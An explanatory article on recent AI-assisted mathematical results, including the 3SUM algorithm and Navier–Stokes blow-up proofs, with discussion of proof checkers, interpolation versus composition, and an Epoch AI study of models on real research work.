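The systems behind these results worked in very different ways. A famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had found OpenAI's solution, which allows a smooth outside force. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes a much simpler case from May, a conjecture about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart.

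| Result | How the system found it |
|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | A straightforward query to a chatbot |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | One session of 16 million output tokens |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | A research system running for three days |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | About 10,000 agents over 88 hours |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Mathematicians with heavy AI assistance |

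Trying a huge number of ideas and using a proof checker to throw out the bad ones can explain only part of such successes. Checking matters, because models produce convincing but wrong proofs. Maier notes that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in October, none of them formally checked, after a sign error came to light. But a checker such as Lean can confirm only that a step is valid, not that it leads towards the theorem, so the model has to be good at choosing which steps to try. Suppose a proof requires 30 correct choices, with ten plausible options each time. Random guessing would succeed about once in 10³⁰ attempts, far too rarely even for 10,000 agents. If the model makes each choice correctly 80% of the time, about one attempt in 800 succeeds, and the checker can pick it out.

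Formal checking also seems to have played little part in discovering the 3SUM algorithm. The only Lean check that Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe took place after they had finished the paper.

### Why a system's success does not settle what one pass does

The 3SUM session took about 16 million passes through the network, one for each token. In some passes the model may have recalled Schönhage's identity. In others it may have chosen a technique because it had worked on a similar problem, or applied a rule of algebra to an expression it had never seen. The finished proof would be the same in each case. Much of the composition may also have happened across the written steps rather than within any single pass.

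It can also be hard to tell how much of a result came from the model rather than from other software or people. Aaronson does not know how much PSI's research system contributed to the proof and how much the model did. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) report in *After Math* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement started a debate over what the humans and the machines had each contributed.

The published proofs in related work by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster do not show which ideas came from the AI model, so its contribution is hard to separate from theirs. As Tao (2026) explains, they extended an approach by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which adds small, rapidly varying ripples to a flow, lets the flow amplify them until they take over, and then adds the next set. Earlier work on similar equations needed an outside force that was not completely smooth, but the new proofs, which contain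 significant AI input, use a smooth one. In November they removed the force altogether, with what Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls heavy use of AI.

Researchers could learn more by tracing circuits inside the models, as they have for short sums, but the models behind several of these results are not public. It is also unclear how often such systems fail. Aaronson was surprised that the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October results, and assumed OpenAI had tried it.

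### What the theorems rule out

The theorems refute the claim that systems built on language models can only retrieve known answers or average them. Every earlier algorithm for 3SUM took n² steps, apart from small factors, so any average of them would too. For matrix multiplication, a guess between the expected exponent of 2 and the record of 2.371 might have been close to 9/4, but it would not have provided a proof. Each step of a proof has to follow exactly from earlier ones, so blending similar proofs can't produce a new one unless something corrects the errors that blending introduces.

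A model could still use a problem's similarity to past ones to choose which methods to try, and then carry out each step by a learned rule. It would be interpolating when it chooses methods and composing when it applies them, much as human mathematicians often do. The 3SUM algorithm and the Aaronson–Ambainis proof fit this description well. The lower bound for matrix multiplication may go beyond it, because that proof seems to have required new parts.

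The theorems also do not show that a model applies rules reliably everywhere, because a search for a proof can succeed even if most attempts fail. Earlier in 2026, leading models at low reasoning settings still made many illegal moves on random chess boards.

### Research tasks without a proof checker

Mathematics is unusual in having a fixed goal and a reliable test of success. The research group Epoch AI studied work that has neither, using tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In the November round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing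 ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

Reusing ideas does not by itself show that a model only interpolates, since the 3SUM algorithm reuses ideas from 1969, 1981 and 1982. The models' reliance on their first attempts is a clearer difference from PSI's system, which improved its result twice after finding a proof. Lean could verify the final version, but no program can confirm that one research plan is better than another. The models could not judge this reliably either, because they preferred their own output to better human work.

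The two sets of results also come from different conditions. Epoch AI tested released models, while most of the theorems came from internal ones, some of which used far more computation. The study therefore does not show that the systems that proved the theorems would fail at Epoch's tasks. It does suggest that a system can be good at combining ideas towards a stated goal without having the judgement to decide which goals and findings are worth pursuing.
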